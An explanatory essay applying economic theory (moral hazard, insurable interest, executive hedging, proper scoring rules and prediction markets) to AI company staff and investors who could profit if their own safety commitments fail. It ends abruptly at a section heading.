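# When AI developers, investors and safety staff profit if their own safety commitments fail

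## The problem and a simple model of it

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer or its staff to do something costly for safety, such as delaying the release of a model until it has passed certain tests. Many of the people who must keep these promises also own things whose value depends on whether they do, such as shares in the company or its rivals, or sometimes bets. If what they own is worth more when the promise fails, they have a financial reason to let it fail, or at least to try less hard to keep it. Economists have studied the same problem in insurance, farming and executive pay, and Britain has had a statute against one version of it since 1774.

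Suppose an engineer runs safety tests at an AI company that has promised not to release its next model until the model passes them. Two weeks before the release date, the model fails one. The engineer can report the failure, which would delay the release by some months, or rerun the test with slightly different settings until the model passes. The engineer also owns company stock that will be worth $600,000 if the release goes ahead on time and $500,000 if it is delayed. An engineer who reports the failure will therefore lose $100,000 and have to sit through some unpleasant meetings. One who keeps quiet will avoid both, as long as nobody looks closely at the test.

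### Terms and instruments

A position is anything a person or firm holds whose value depends on an outcome, such as the engineer's stock. A hedge is a position that offsets the loss from another position or from a bad outcome. Net exposure is what a person gains or loses from an outcome across all their positions, and their incentives depend on it. An engineer who owns the company's stock but has bet even more heavily against it gains from a delay, but an observer who knew only about the stock would conclude that the engineer loses from one.

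The company in this example is the principal and the engineer is the agent. In *Risk, Incentives and Insurance*, Stiglitz (1983) describes the principal as the party who is affected by the agent's actions and cannot control them directly, but can influence them through the design of a contract. The public is a principal in a looser sense, since it depends on the engineer's care but has no contract with the engineer.

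Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss from failure and nobody can observe the effort. Stiglitz stresses that the problem arises only when risk, insurance and imperfect information are all present. If the company could see how carefully the engineer tested, it could require a level of care in the contract and pay only if the engineer met it. But a model may pass because it is safe or because the engineer tested it carelessly, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. Lawyers sometimes use the term to mean the incentive to cause the insured event on purpose and collect the payment, as in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Summary of Responses to Issues Paper 10* (2016).

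Several financial instruments can create or cancel these exposures. A share is part-ownership of a company, and its price moves with what investors expect the company to earn. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell a share at a fixed price up to a set date. In a short sale, a trader borrows a share, sells it and later buys it back to return it, profiting if the price has fallen. A collar combines an option to sell a share at a low price with a promise to sell it at a high one, so the share's owner gains or loses only from price movements between the two. In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments, such as the return on a company's stock for a fixed rate of interest. An event contract, the kind traded on prediction markets, pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise.

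### Hedges, direct exposures and truncated losses

Discussions of this subject often run together three things that work differently.

A true hedge offsets the penalty for failing. Suppose the engineer stands to lose a $200,000 bonus if the commitment fails, and buys a contract that pays $200,000 if it does. The bonus is still in the employment contract, but the engineer ends up with the same money whether or not the commitment fails. In Stiglitz's example, insurance has the same effect on a smoker with hospital cover, who pays only a fraction of the cost of the cancer that smoking may cause.

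A direct exposure involves no penalty to offset. The engineer's stock is an example, because the company granted it as ordinary pay and it happens to be worth more when the company drops a commitment that costs time or revenue. With a truncated loss, the holder may gain nothing from the failure itself, but their own loss is capped. If a released model does a billion dollars of damage, limited liability means that a shareholder with $600,000 of stock loses at most $600,000, and other people bear the rest.

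The same share can therefore encourage safety or discourage it, depending on which effect is larger. Suppose that releasing the faulty model on time carries a probability q of an accident that makes the stock worthless, and that a delay would remove the danger. Releasing is then worth (1 − q) × $600,000 to the engineer on average, and delaying is worth $500,000. The engineer therefore gains on average by staying silent about the failed test unless q is at least one in six. Even with a one-in-ten chance of destroying the company, silence is worth $40,000 more on average than reporting. This calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the company.

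### The effort model

Economists usually call the agent's hidden choice "effort". In his Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word literally, since the same model fits a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient or a chief executive answering to a board. For the engineer, effort means repeating a suspicious test, writing down the result and defending it to colleagues who want to ship.

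Let e be the probability that the agent keeps the commitment, somewhere between 0 and 1, and let the agent choose it. Effort costs the agent ce²/2, where c is a fixed number that sets how hard the work is. Squaring e makes each further step towards certainty more expensive than the last. The agent earns R if the commitment is kept and H if it fails. The agent's expected payoff is then

eR + (1 − e)H − ce²/2.

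A slightly higher e swaps a little of H for a little of R, which is worth R − H per unit of e. The extra effort costs ce per unit. The agent does best by raising e until the cost has caught up with the gain, which happens at

e = (R − H)/c.

If H is at least as large as R, the best choice is zero. If R − H exceeds c, the best choice is 1. Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak (2002), in *Empowerment and Efficiency*, use the same formula to study sharecroppers in West Bengal. In their model, a tenant is paid one wage after a good crop and another after a bad one. The tenant chooses effort equal to the difference between the wages divided by c, and makes no effort if the two wages are equal.

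Suppose R = $200,000 and c = $400,000. If the agent gains nothing from failure (H = 0), it chooses e = 0.5 and keeps the commitment half the time. If failure pays $100,000, effort drops to 0.25. Effort reaches zero when H reaches $200,000, even though the bonus for success is unchanged.

The value of e depends only on the gap between R and H. Giving the engineer another $100,000 in both cases would not change e, and neither would the price of a hedge bought in advance, because the engineer has spent that money in either case. Stock affects e through H. If the chance of a ruinous accident is one in ten, the engineer's stock adds $40,000 on average to the payoff from failure, so e falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the chance is one in four, the stock subtracts $50,000 on average, and e rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

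If a failure costs other people $400,000 or more, a low figure for a serious accident, the best level of effort for everyone taken together is e = 1, and achieving it through pay alone requires a gap of $400,000. Fines can contribute to that gap only up to the amount a person is able to pay. In Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak's model, when a tenant has very little wealth and poor alternatives and the landlord cannot threaten eviction, the landlord's most profitable contract produces only half the efficient effort. The landlord cannot take much from the tenant after a bad harvest, so widening the gap means paying more after a good one, and beyond a certain point the additional pay exceeds the value of the extra crop.

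Another difficulty with raising R is that the principal has to base pay on something measurable. Holmström points to the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts, and concludes that firms usually do best to avoid powerful financial incentives. A large bonus for every passed safety test could easily lead to more passes without making models safer.

### An agent who cares about the outcome

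So far the agent cares only about money and effort. Many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they care about the result, and the model can include this. Let M be the amount of money that keeping the commitment is worth to the agent personally, over and above any pay. The best effort becomes

e = (R − H + M)/c.

The extra term follows *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005), which studies organisations such as schools, hospitals and charities. In the paper's model, effort equals the bonus plus the agent's own motivation, and Besley and Ghatak call motivation a "perfect substitute" for the bonus. M must therefore match H dollar for dollar to restore effort to its level before failure became profitable.

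| Payoff if the commitment fails (H) | Effort with M = 0 | M needed for e = 0.5 | M needed for e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.5 | $0 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.25 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | 0 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $300,000 | 0 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

For some outcomes M is very large. Stiglitz notes that the main reason drivers avoid large car accidents is probably to stay alive, so even full insurance for the monetary loss hardly changes how they drive, though it may matter for small accidents. Similarly, $100,000 of stock would presumably make little difference to an engineer who believed that a release would kill people. The stock is more likely to affect the engineer's decision in ambiguous cases, such as when a test result is borderline or the engineer suspects that a procedure is too strict.

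An agent who cares may still put in less effort when failure pays. An engineer with M = $100,000 chooses e = 0.75 when failure pays nothing and 0.5 when it pays $100,000. An indifferent engineer's effort falls by the same 0.25, but from a lower starting point. Only an agent with more than enough motivation for maximum effort can face some H without changing behaviour.

An employer may also use up the advantage by cutting bonuses. Besley and Ghatak find that motivated agents optimally receive lower bonuses, and none at all if they care more than the employer does and have poor alternatives elsewhere. A company that relies on its safety staff's convictions in this way has a small R, so even a modest H can outweigh the financial reward for keeping the commitment. Agents in Besley and Ghatak's model also value success more in an organisation whose mission matches their own. An engineer who thinks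 the company's lead over its rivals is itself good for safety may put a low value on a commitment that slows the company down.

M is fixed in the model, as it is in Besley and Ghatak's, though they note that other researchers think explicit incentives can change people's motivation. If owning a lot of stock gradually leads someone to believe that the tests are too strict, M falls as H rises and the figures in the table are too optimistic. The agent in the model is also indifferent to risk, unlike most people. Risk aversion gives people an honest reason to hedge, and it is why Holmström describes incentive pay as a trade-off between motivating agents and exposing them to luck. Because effort cannot go below zero, the model cannot represent an agent who actively works to make the commitment fail.

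### Insurable interest

That last possibility arose early in insurance. In eighteenth-century Britain, people could buy policies on the lives of strangers and collect when the strangers died. The *Life Assurance Act 1774* called this "a mischievous kind of gaming". It voided any policy on a life, "or on any other event or events whatsoever", if the beneficiary had no interest in that life or event. It exempted genuine insurance on ships, goods and merchandise. Lawyers call the requirement to have such an interest "insurable interest". In simple terms, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the person who takes out the insurance must stand to benefit if the insured thing survives, or to suffer if it is lost or damaged.

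Parliament seems to have worried more about gambling than about murder. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made this point for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), but he also gave the argument from incentives its best-known wording when he wrote that a policy on a life in which the buyer has no interest creates "a sinister counter-interest in having the life come to an end". The case concerned a man who needed money for an operation and sold his own life policy to a doctor for $100 and the doctor's promise to pay the remaining premiums. The Court upheld the sale. The original policy was valid, and Holmes thought that letting a man transfer it to someone he was not afraid to trust was very different from letting anybody bet on any life.

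The third section of the 1774 Act is the closest to the effort model. It limits what the insured can recover to the value of their interest, so it permits a hedge but forbids a net gain. Such a rule would let the engineer with $200,000 of pay at stake buy up to $200,000 of cover, which removes any financial reason to cause the failure. But with cover of exactly $200,000, H equals R and effort falls to zero, because the engineer has no financial reason to prevent the failure either.

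Insurers have another tool for that, the deductible, which is the part of a loss the customer must bear. Holmström gives the example of a break-in, where precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much damage follows. The best contract then charges the owner a deductible whenever a break-in happens and covers all the damage beyond it, because the amount of damage gives no further evidence of how careful the owner was. If the engineer had to bear the first $100,000 of the lost bonus, H would be $100,000 and effort would recover to 0.25.

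Some insurance scholars think that the cap on recovery makes the separate requirement of an interest redundant, at least for policies that only compensate for losses. John Birds argued this to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, and Gary Meggitt has written that the doctrine "serves no practical or legal purpose". Most respondents to the Commissions preferred to keep and clarify the requirement. Of the 24 who addressed the question, 21 agreed or broadly agreed that a statute should set out the law for this kind of insurance. The City of London Law Society said that requiring an interest at the time of the loss distinguishes insurance from contracts such as credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower defaults and typically carry no such requirement. The buyer of a credit derivative may never have lent the borrower anything, and someone who buys an event contract on a broken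 safety commitment may likewise have no loss to insure.

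## How a private hedge weakens an incentive contract

Economists have studied hedges like the one on the engineer's bonus mainly among company managers. Shareholders pay managers partly in stock so that they will work to raise its price. Since the 1990s, investment banks have offered managers ways to pass the risk of that stock to someone else. The harm depends largely on who can see the hedge and which risk it removes.

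### A secret sale

Suppose a manager produces output x = e + noise, where e is effort and the noise is luck, which averages zero and has variance σ². Effort is now a quantity of work rather than the probability of keeping a promise, but it still costs the manager ce²/2. The company can see x but not e, so it pays a + βx, a fixed salary a plus a share β of output. An extra unit of effort earns the manager β and costs ce, so the manager chooses e = β/c.

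The manager then secretly sells a share h of output to outside buyers. The cash from the sale is the same whether x turns out high or low, so it doesn't affect how hard the manager works. Effort depends only on the remaining exposure, k = β − h, and falls to k/c. A manager with β = 0.4 who sells half of that share works half as hard, while the contract on file still promises 40% of output.

To work out how much the manager would sell, the model needs a price and a dislike of risk. Let buyers pay p for each unit of output, and let the manager value an uncertain income at its average minus r/2 times its variance, where r measures risk aversion. Once the manager has chosen the best effort for a given k, the payoff is

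a + (β − k)p + k²/(2c) − rσ²k²/2.

Suppose also that trade is anonymous. No buyer knows what the manager has sold to others, so p does not fall as the manager sells more. Keeping slightly more exposure then changes the manager's payoff at a rate of k/c − rσ²k − p. Competing buyers understand the manager's incentives, so they expect the output to be worth k/c and pay that price. Substituting p = k/c leaves −rσ²k, which is negative whenever k is above zero. The manager therefore gains by selling more until k = 0. At that point the manager has no stake in the output and makes no effort, and the buyers, who foresee this, pay nothing.

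Giving the whole share away for nothing is the manager's best choice only if rσ²c is greater than 1. At a price of zero, keeping an exposure of k adds k²(1/c − rσ²)/2 to the value of the salary. Under that condition, this amount is negative for any nonzero k, so the manager would rather lose the share than carry its risk. The company cannot fix the problem by offering a larger share, because the condition does not depend on β.

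If rσ²c is less than 1, k = 0 is a minimum, and a manager who faces a price of zero keeps the whole share and works. At any other price the manager sells either everything or nothing, because the payoff curves upwards in k. Buyers who know this will assume that a manager who offers to sell has sold everything and stopped working, so they offer next to nothing and the manager keeps the share. This protection fails if buyers can't tell the manager from ordinary investors. The price then stays near β/c, the output that people expect from a manager who has sold nothing, and the manager does better to sell everything, whatever the value of rσ²c.

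### When the bank can see the hedge

A manager who hedges through a single bank may have to show the bank the employment contract and the full size of the hedge. Dye and Sridhar (2016), in *Hedging Executive Compensation Risk through Investment Banks*, analyse this case. The manager swaps part of the variable pay for a fixed sum, and the bank sets the sum according to how hard the manager will work afterwards. Each further sale therefore lowers the price of everything the manager sells. If the bank charges no fee, the manager receives a + βk/c on average, however the income divides between salary, retained share and swap. Subtracting the costs of effort and risk gives

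a + βk/c − k²/(2c) − rσ²k²/2,

which is greatest at

k = β/(1 + rσ²c).

The manager still hedges but always keeps some of the original share. The manager keeps two-thirds of it if rσ²c = 0.5 and 40% if rσ²c = 1.5. In the second case, an anonymous hedge would have left the manager with none of it.

A company that expects the hedge can compensate for it. If managers could not hedge, the best share to offer would be β = 1/(1 + rσ²c), which balances extra effort against the extra pay that a risk-averse manager demands for bearing risk. A company that expects a hedge offers β = 1 instead, and the manager cuts the exposure back to exactly 1/(1 + rσ²c), so effort and the company's value are the same as without the hedge. The company is worse off if it does not expect the hedge. For example, with rσ²c = 1.5, it offers 0.4 and the manager keeps only 0.16. Any fee that the bank charges for the swap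 also makes the company worse off, since the company must pay the manager enough to cover it.

In all of these cases, an outsider who reads only the contract will overestimate the manager's incentive. Dye and Sridhar make the same point about researchers and journalists who study executive pay. They assume that rσ²c is below 1, which they call the typical situation, but the values they chose for their own graphs make it 1.5. It would be unwise to assume that it is either above or below 1 for real managers.

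### Random inspection

Shareholders can usually find out what a manager has traded only through expensive monitoring. *Managerial Hedging and Portfolio Monitoring* (Bisin, Gottardi and Rampini, 2008) works out the best contract for shareholders in this position. In its model, a firm earns either a high or a low cash flow, and the high one is more likely if the manager works hard. The manager can trade claims on the cash flow anonymously with any number of dealers. The dealers assume that a manager who buys protection will stop working hard, and they charge accordingly.

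The shareholders commit in advance to a probability of inspecting the manager's portfolio once the results are in. An inspection reveals every hedge. The shareholders can then seize whatever a hedge pays out, while the manager still owes any payments it requires. They cannot cut the manager's ordinary pay as a punishment. Bisin and colleagues chose this mild penalty because shareholders had limited legal options against managers who hedged. They also assume that a manager who owned the firm's entire cash flow would rather work hard than insure it fully and slack off. That assumption has the same role as rσ²c < 1 in the linear model, and it lets shareholders obtain high effort even without inspections if they design the pay correctly.

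In the best contract, shareholders inspect only after poor results, because a hedge against the firm's bad luck pays nothing in a good year and would leave them nothing to seize. When inspections are rare, shareholders also widen the gap between good-year and bad-year pay. A wider gap gives the manager more risk to hedge, but it also makes the package worth less to a manager who plans to hedge. Hedging means selling good-year income, now a larger share of the pay, to suspicious dealers at a low price.

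The paper's worked example shows how strong this effect is. The firm earns 1.25 in a good year and 0.25 in a bad one, and hard work raises the chance of a good year from one in four to three in four. At fair odds, a hard-working manager could give up 1 in a good year to receive 3 in a bad one, but the dealers expect slacking and demand 3 in a good year for every 1 they pay out in a bad one. The best contracts are then as follows.

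| Chance of inspection after a bad year | Pay in a good year | Pay in a bad year without inspection | Pay in a bad year with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.121 | 0.637 | – |
| 20% | 1.112 | 0.675 | 0.627 |
| About 39% or more | 1.109 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

The last row is the contract shareholders would write if they could see every trade. They can therefore get the same result by checking the manager's trades about 40% of the time after a bad year. If they can also penalize a manager they catch hedging, a fine of 0.05 on an average salary of 1 lowers the required rate to about 14%.

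The loss from never inspecting is modest in this example, mainly because the dealers' suspicion already limits hedging. The gap between good and bad pay is about 11% wider than in the last row, and for the manager the extra risk is equivalent to losing a little over half a percent of pay. Bisin and colleagues expect that hedging would be cheaper for managers, and the problem more severe, in a market with more ordinary investors, which agrees with the linear model.

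In the middle row, a manager who has done nothing wrong earns less after an inspection than without one. Low pay after an inspection makes losing a hedge hurt more, and higher pay without one reduces the desire to hedge. Shareholders also have a reason to carry out the inspections they promised, because each one saves them money. This result depends on the penalty. If shareholders could cut a cheating manager's pay to a fixed minimum, the best contract might instead reward honest managers for being open to inspection.

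### Market risk and a manager's own performance

So far the manager has hedged output, which depends on effort. Many hedges instead remove risks that effort doesn't affect. Output can be written as x = e + g + noise, where g is the part that rises and falls with the whole market. A manager who bets against a broad stock index can remove the exposure to g and still keep the full share β of whatever their effort adds. Effort stays at β/c, and the manager bears less risk. By contrast, a swap on the company's own stock also sells the return on effort.

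Dye and Sridhar find that shareholders can gain from harmless hedges. Suppose the manager can buy, at a fair price, an instrument whose correlation with output is ρ. At best it reduces the variance of the manager's exposure from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²). If rσ²c = 0.5 and ρ² = 0.5, the best exposure for the manager rises from 0.67 to 0.8, and the company's value rises by 20%. But a manager who is free to buy this instrument can also buy swaps that only weaken incentives. Allowing the manager to hedge therefore helps shareholders when fees are low and hurts them when the useful instrument is expensive.

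If a company understands the hedging instrument as well as its manager does, it can forbid private hedging and write the hedge into the manager's contract. The company gains by doing this whenever the bank charges more than a fair price for the hedge. But in a version of the model where only the manager knows whether the hedge will work, the company may do better to let the manager decide whether to hedge.

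Hedging market risk can still distort a manager's other choices. *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value* (Acharya and Bisin, 2009) studies managers who can hedge market-wide risk but cannot trade their own company's stock. This gives them a reason to prefer projects whose risks they can hedge. In the paper's example, a drug company's chief executive chooses between research on a new drug and a sales campaign for existing ones. The research may fail for reasons that affect no other company, while sales depend on the demand for drugs in general. The chief executive may choose the sales campaign even if the research would be better for shareholders. If many managers do the same, companies' fortunes move together more than they should.

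In some cases the best response is to give managers a smaller stake, since a larger one makes them more eager to escape company-specific risk. Acharya and Bisin also warn against contracts that simply remove market movements from a manager's pay. Managers in their model have to pay to hedge market risk, which discourages them from taking on too much of it. If a contract removed that risk for free, they would have less reason to limit it.

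Cvitanić, Henderson and Lazrak (2014), in *On managerial risk-taking incentives when compensation may be hedged against*, reach a more favourable result about contracts tied to the market. In one version of their model, the manager does not want to hedge when pay depends linearly on output and on the logarithm of an index's return, plausibly because the contract already provides the market exposure the manager would have bought. The results differ mainly because the company in this model can observe both the manager's effort and the riskiness of the manager's choices, while investors in Acharya and Bisin's model cannot observe the choice of project.

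### What insiders did

In 1994 Lorne Weil, the chief executive of the gaming company Autotote, entered a swap with Bankers Trust covering 500,000 shares worth $13.4 million. The bank took on any gain or loss in the share price, and Weil received a return linked to a standard interest rate. He gave diversification as his reason. The stock then fell by 20%. *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2009), a preliminary draft, describes the deal and credits it with helping to start an industry.

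*Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon, 2001) studied the early disclosed hedges. Bisin and colleagues count 90 transactions in that sample, nearly all of them collars. The people who hedged were generally high-ranking, and the hedges reduced their effective ownership by about 25% on average. In the linear model, where effort is proportional to ownership, their effort would also fall by a quarter, but the study measured holdings, not effort.

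The 2009 draft covers a much larger sample of over 2,000 hedges, made by more than 1,000 insiders at over 900 firms between 1996 and 2006. The researchers found them in the forms on which American insiders report their trades, often in the footnotes. Besides collars and swaps, insiders commonly used prepaid variable forwards and exchange funds. A prepaid variable forward gives the insider cash in exchange for delivering shares later, and protects against a fall in price much as a collar does. In an exchange fund, insiders from many companies pool their shares so that each owns part of a varied portfolio. The draft compares each company's stock with that of similar companies over the 250 trading days before and after the hedge.

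| Instrument | Average share of holdings in the hedge | Relative return before | Relative return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Prepaid variable forward | 28% | +17% | −8% |
| Exchange fund | 9% | +37% | +11% |

Insiders evidently tended to hedge after their stock had risen. Gains were similar before collars and exchange funds, but the stocks performed very differently afterward, so a general tendency for successful stocks to fall back cannot easily explain the pattern. Bettis and colleagues think insiders used collars and forwards partly to act on private bad news. As support, they found that companies whose insiders used these instruments were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and restate their earnings. An exchange fund is a poor way to avoid losses from bad news because it takes months to assemble and the bank that runs it cares about its performance.

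Reduced effort could also have contributed to the falls, but the data cannot show whether a manager foresaw trouble or stopped trying to avoid it. The data also omit undisclosed hedges, which are the most harmful kind according to the theory. Hedging continued after the sample period. Dye and Sridhar cite a press count of 107 companies that reported hedging by their executives in 2009, up from 48 in 2007, and a report that over a quarter of Goldman Sachs partners hedged their pay between 2007 and 2010.

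### Weather derivatives as a natural experiment

Companies that hedge probably differ in other ways from companies that do not, so it is hard to learn how hedging affects contracts by comparing the two. *Corporate Hedging and the Design of Incentive-Compensation Contracts* (Armstrong, Glaeser and Huang, 2016) uses a sharper comparison from the American utility industry. Before 1997, utilities had few good ways to insure against mild winters or cool summers. Then dealers began to offer weather derivatives, which pay according to measurements such as temperature. Washington Gas, for example, paid $2.5 million for protection against a warm winter in Virginia in 2006–07. The contract would have paid up to $9.4 million, but it paid nothing because the winter was colder than usual.

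The researchers used revenue records from 1980 to 1997 to divide utilities into those more and less exposed to the weather. They then compared how chief executives' pay changed in the two groups after the derivatives became available. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that pay in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The more exposed utilities used the derivatives more, and their stock prices became less sensitive to the weather.

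Total pay for their chief executives fell relative to the other group, which fits the idea that part of a manager's pay compensates for risk. The executives' incentives also weakened. The sensitivity of their stock and options to the share price fell by 8.1% on average, and the sensitivity to the share price's volatility fell by 34.3%. *Contracting with controllable risk* (Armstrong, Glaeser and Huang, 2022), the published version, also reports reductions in both pay and equity incentives.

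The fall in incentives contradicts the simple linear model, in which less noise makes a larger β worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues argue that theory gives no clear prediction in general, because a manager's actions usually affect both the average and the variability of results. The formula for the best β is therefore a poor guide to how boards set pay, even if the model describes the manager's side correctly.

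The experiment also concerns a different kind of hedge from the collar or swap, because the company bought it and it covered temperatures in Virginia, which no chief executive can change. *Managerial Incentives, Financial Innovation, and Risk-Management Policies* (Kim, Lee and Titman, 2025) explains why such hedging may strengthen incentives. The hedge removes luck from a company's profits, so profits are a better measure of the manager's work. But a manager whose pay rises steeply with profits may use the same derivatives to gamble, and preventing this can cost so much that the company does better to ban the derivatives. Kim and colleagues leave personal hedges out of their model, noting that financial firms effectively ban or closely monitor them.

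### From managers to safety staff

The literature on managers assumes that the original contract rewards the right thing, but company stock may not do so for someone who works on safety. The engineer whose shares lost value when a failed test delayed the release would have lost no money by reporting the test if those shares had been fully hedged. The hedge would then have strengthened the safety commitment. A hedge weakens the commitment when the chance of a ruinous accident is high enough for the stock to reward caution. A company that bans its staff from hedging preserves the incentives its stock gives them, whether or not those incentives favor safety.

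A bonus for safety itself would at least reward the right thing, but the company would need a way to measure safety. Accidents are rare, so a careless team may go years without one while a careful team has one through bad luck. In the linear model, this noise means a large σ², which lowers the best β and raises the fraction that a manager hedges away. With rσ²c = 4, the company offers a share of 0.2. A visible hedge that the company did not expect would reduce that to 0.04, and an anonymous hedge would reduce it to zero. The engineer also could not easily remove this noise with a harmless bet on the market, since the noise has little to do with the market.

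Inspection works less well when problems surface late. Shareholders in Bisin and colleagues' model inspect after a bad result because that is when the hedge pays out. Suppose an engineer hedges a stock grant for two years, sells the shares as soon as the company allows it, and leaves. A year later, someone discovers a flaw in the AI model. By then the hedge has expired and there is no payout to seize. To catch the hedge, the company would have had to inspect while everything appeared to be going well, when inspection has no value in Bisin and colleagues' model.

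The distinction between market risk and a person's own performance carries over more easily. An engineer who bets against a basket of AI companies is protected from an industry slump but still exposed to what happens at their own employer. A contract that pays if the employer breaks a particular safety promise hedges the engineer's own work. Acharya and Bisin's argument suggests that the industry bet has a subtler problem, because staff who can hedge only the industry's risk may prefer to follow the industry, even when their own tests give them a reason to wait. A company that delays a release on its own takes a risk its rivals do not share, while one that releases when they do will tend to rise and fall with them. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens at AI companies.

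Bisin and colleagues suggest that banks would be reluctant to insure bonuses that are not a simple function of the share price. A safety bonus that depended on a panel's judgement might be hard to hedge for the same reason. But an engineer might not need a bank or a contract that matched the bonus exactly. If the panel's decision depended heavily on a public event, such as whether the company released a model before a certain date, a bet on that event could make up for much of a lost bonus.

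## Betting on an outcome you can influence

An engineer who wants to bet on a release date needs only an account on a prediction market and someone to take the other side, whereas a manager who wants to hedge company stock usually needs a bank. If the engineer can also affect the date, the bet gives them a reason to change it. Researchers use the term "outcome manipulation" for changing an event to win a bet on it. This differs from trading on private information, which is what an engineer does by betting on a delay they heard about but didn't cause.

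### A bet on a late release

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a model ships on time trades at $0.90. The matching "no" contract, which pays $1 if the model ships late, then costs about $0.10. An engineer on the project buys 1,000 "no" contracts for $100. If the model ships on time, the engineer loses the $100. If it ships late, the contracts pay $1,000, a profit of $900.

Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1,000 if a release is delayed. If the chance of a delay is 10%, someone with no influence over the release breaks even on average. An engineer who can raise that chance to 60% by taking longer over a review makes an average profit of $500, and one who can guarantee the delay makes $900. The other traders set their price on the assumption that everyone on the project was trying to ship.

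If the promise in the effort model is to ship on time, the bet adds $1,000 to H, the payoff from failure. If the engineer has a $200,000 bonus for success and c is $400,000, effort falls only from 0.5 to 0.4975. But each dollar spent on the contracts adds ten dollars to H. The engineer could offset the whole bonus with 200,000 contracts, which would cost $20,000 if the price stayed at ten cents, though such a large order would push the price up.

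An AI company that has promised to finish its safety tests before releasing a model may have to delay the release to keep that promise. In that case, a bet on a delay is less worrying than a bet that the company will release the model without finishing the tests. The more outsiders trust the company to keep its promise, the less it costs an insider to bet on breaking it. If a contract that pays $1 when the promise is broken trades at $0.05, an insider can buy $2,000 of potential payout for $100.

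### Proper scoring rules

The theory of these markets builds on an older problem, which is how to pay one forecaster for an honest opinion. A scoring rule sets the payment according to the probability the forecaster states and what then happens. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one they report. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write S(p, q) for the average score that such a forecaster expects. A rule is proper if

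S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q)

for every p and q, so that no false report does better on average than an honest one. It is strictly proper if every false report does worse.

The quadratic rule is a common example. Let x be 1 if the model ships on time and 0 if it ships late, and pay the forecaster 1 − (x − p)², in thousands of dollars. The forecaster then expects

1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p².

This amount changes with p at a rate of 2(q − p), so the best report is p = q. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

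This argument treats q as fixed. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects $1,000 × [1 − q(1 − q)], which is $910 if q is 0.9, $750 if q is 0.5 and $1,000 if q is 0 or 1. Someone who can change q at no cost therefore does best by making the outcome certain and then reporting it truthfully. Every strictly proper rule has this weakness, because an honest forecaster's expected pay, plotted against q, curves upwards and is therefore highest at 0 or 1.

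The quadratic rule alone pays the same for a certain delay as for a certain on-time release, but a market built on it does not. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the usual design, the market scoring rule, in which traders take turns revising a single public forecast. Each trader receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one. If the current forecast gives an on-time release a probability of 0.9, a trader who correctly changes it to 1 gains $10, while one who correctly changes it to 0 gains $810. An engineer who could guarantee either outcome would therefore earn 81 times as much from the delay.

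### The cost of removing the incentive

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study how a principal can avoid encouraging harmful actions when seeking forecasts from agents who can affect the event. Their examples are a market on terrorist attacks, which might encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product release, which might encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives no agent a reason to take an action that makes the principal worse off. Agents may still have a reason to take helpful actions, such as working to speed up a software release, which Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) describe as desirable in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*.

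Shi and colleagues work out which proper scoring rules are principal-aligned. They also prove that, in the worst case, a principal with n forecasters may have to pay up to n times as much for a principal-aligned mechanism as for one that is not. A similar "overpayment" result holds when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

The quadratic rule helps show why the cost grows. For a single forecaster, the company can add a $1,000 bonus if the model ships on time. An honest forecaster's expected pay, in thousands of dollars, becomes 1 + q². This never falls as q rises, so the forecaster has nothing to gain from making a delay more likely. The bonus doubles the most the company might have to pay, from $1,000 to $2,000.

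A company can normally use a market to consult many people cheaply, because it pays each trader their own score minus the previous trader's score. In the total, the intermediate scores cancel, so the company pays only the difference between the last score and the starting one, however many people trade. With a starting forecast of 0.9, that is at most $810.

A bonus written into the scoring rule cancels in the same way, because each trader receives it as part of their own score and gives it back as part of the previous trader's score. A trader who moves the forecast from 0.9 to 0 gains $810 if the model is late and loses $990 if it is on time, so they are $1,800 better off if it is late. To remove that incentive, the company has to promise the trader a separate $1,800 for an on-time release. It has to offer this bonus to every trader, since restricting it to people who bet on a delay would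 reward staff for pretending to expect one. These payments do not cancel, so if ten people trade and the model ships on time, the bonuses cost $18,000. An entry fee could recover some of the money, but then staff would have to make a large bet on the project to take part.

People who already gain from success need a smaller bonus, or none. Hanson has proposed a trading limit based on this. Suppose an on-time release is worth $200 to an employee in professional reputation, and the company judges that a $100 stake in finishing on time is enough to prevent sabotage. The employee may then pay $50 for a contract that returns $100 if the project is late, but may not buy more. The employee would still be $100 better off if the project is on time than if it is late.

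This resembles the 1774 Act's rule that a policyholder can recover no more than the value of their interest, but it is stricter because it leaves the employee with some of the original stake. Staff who have no stake would first need a bonus from the company, which brings back part of the cost that Shi and colleagues identified. The company also has to know about every account an employee uses, which is easier to arrange for an internal market than for a public one.

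### When several insiders trade

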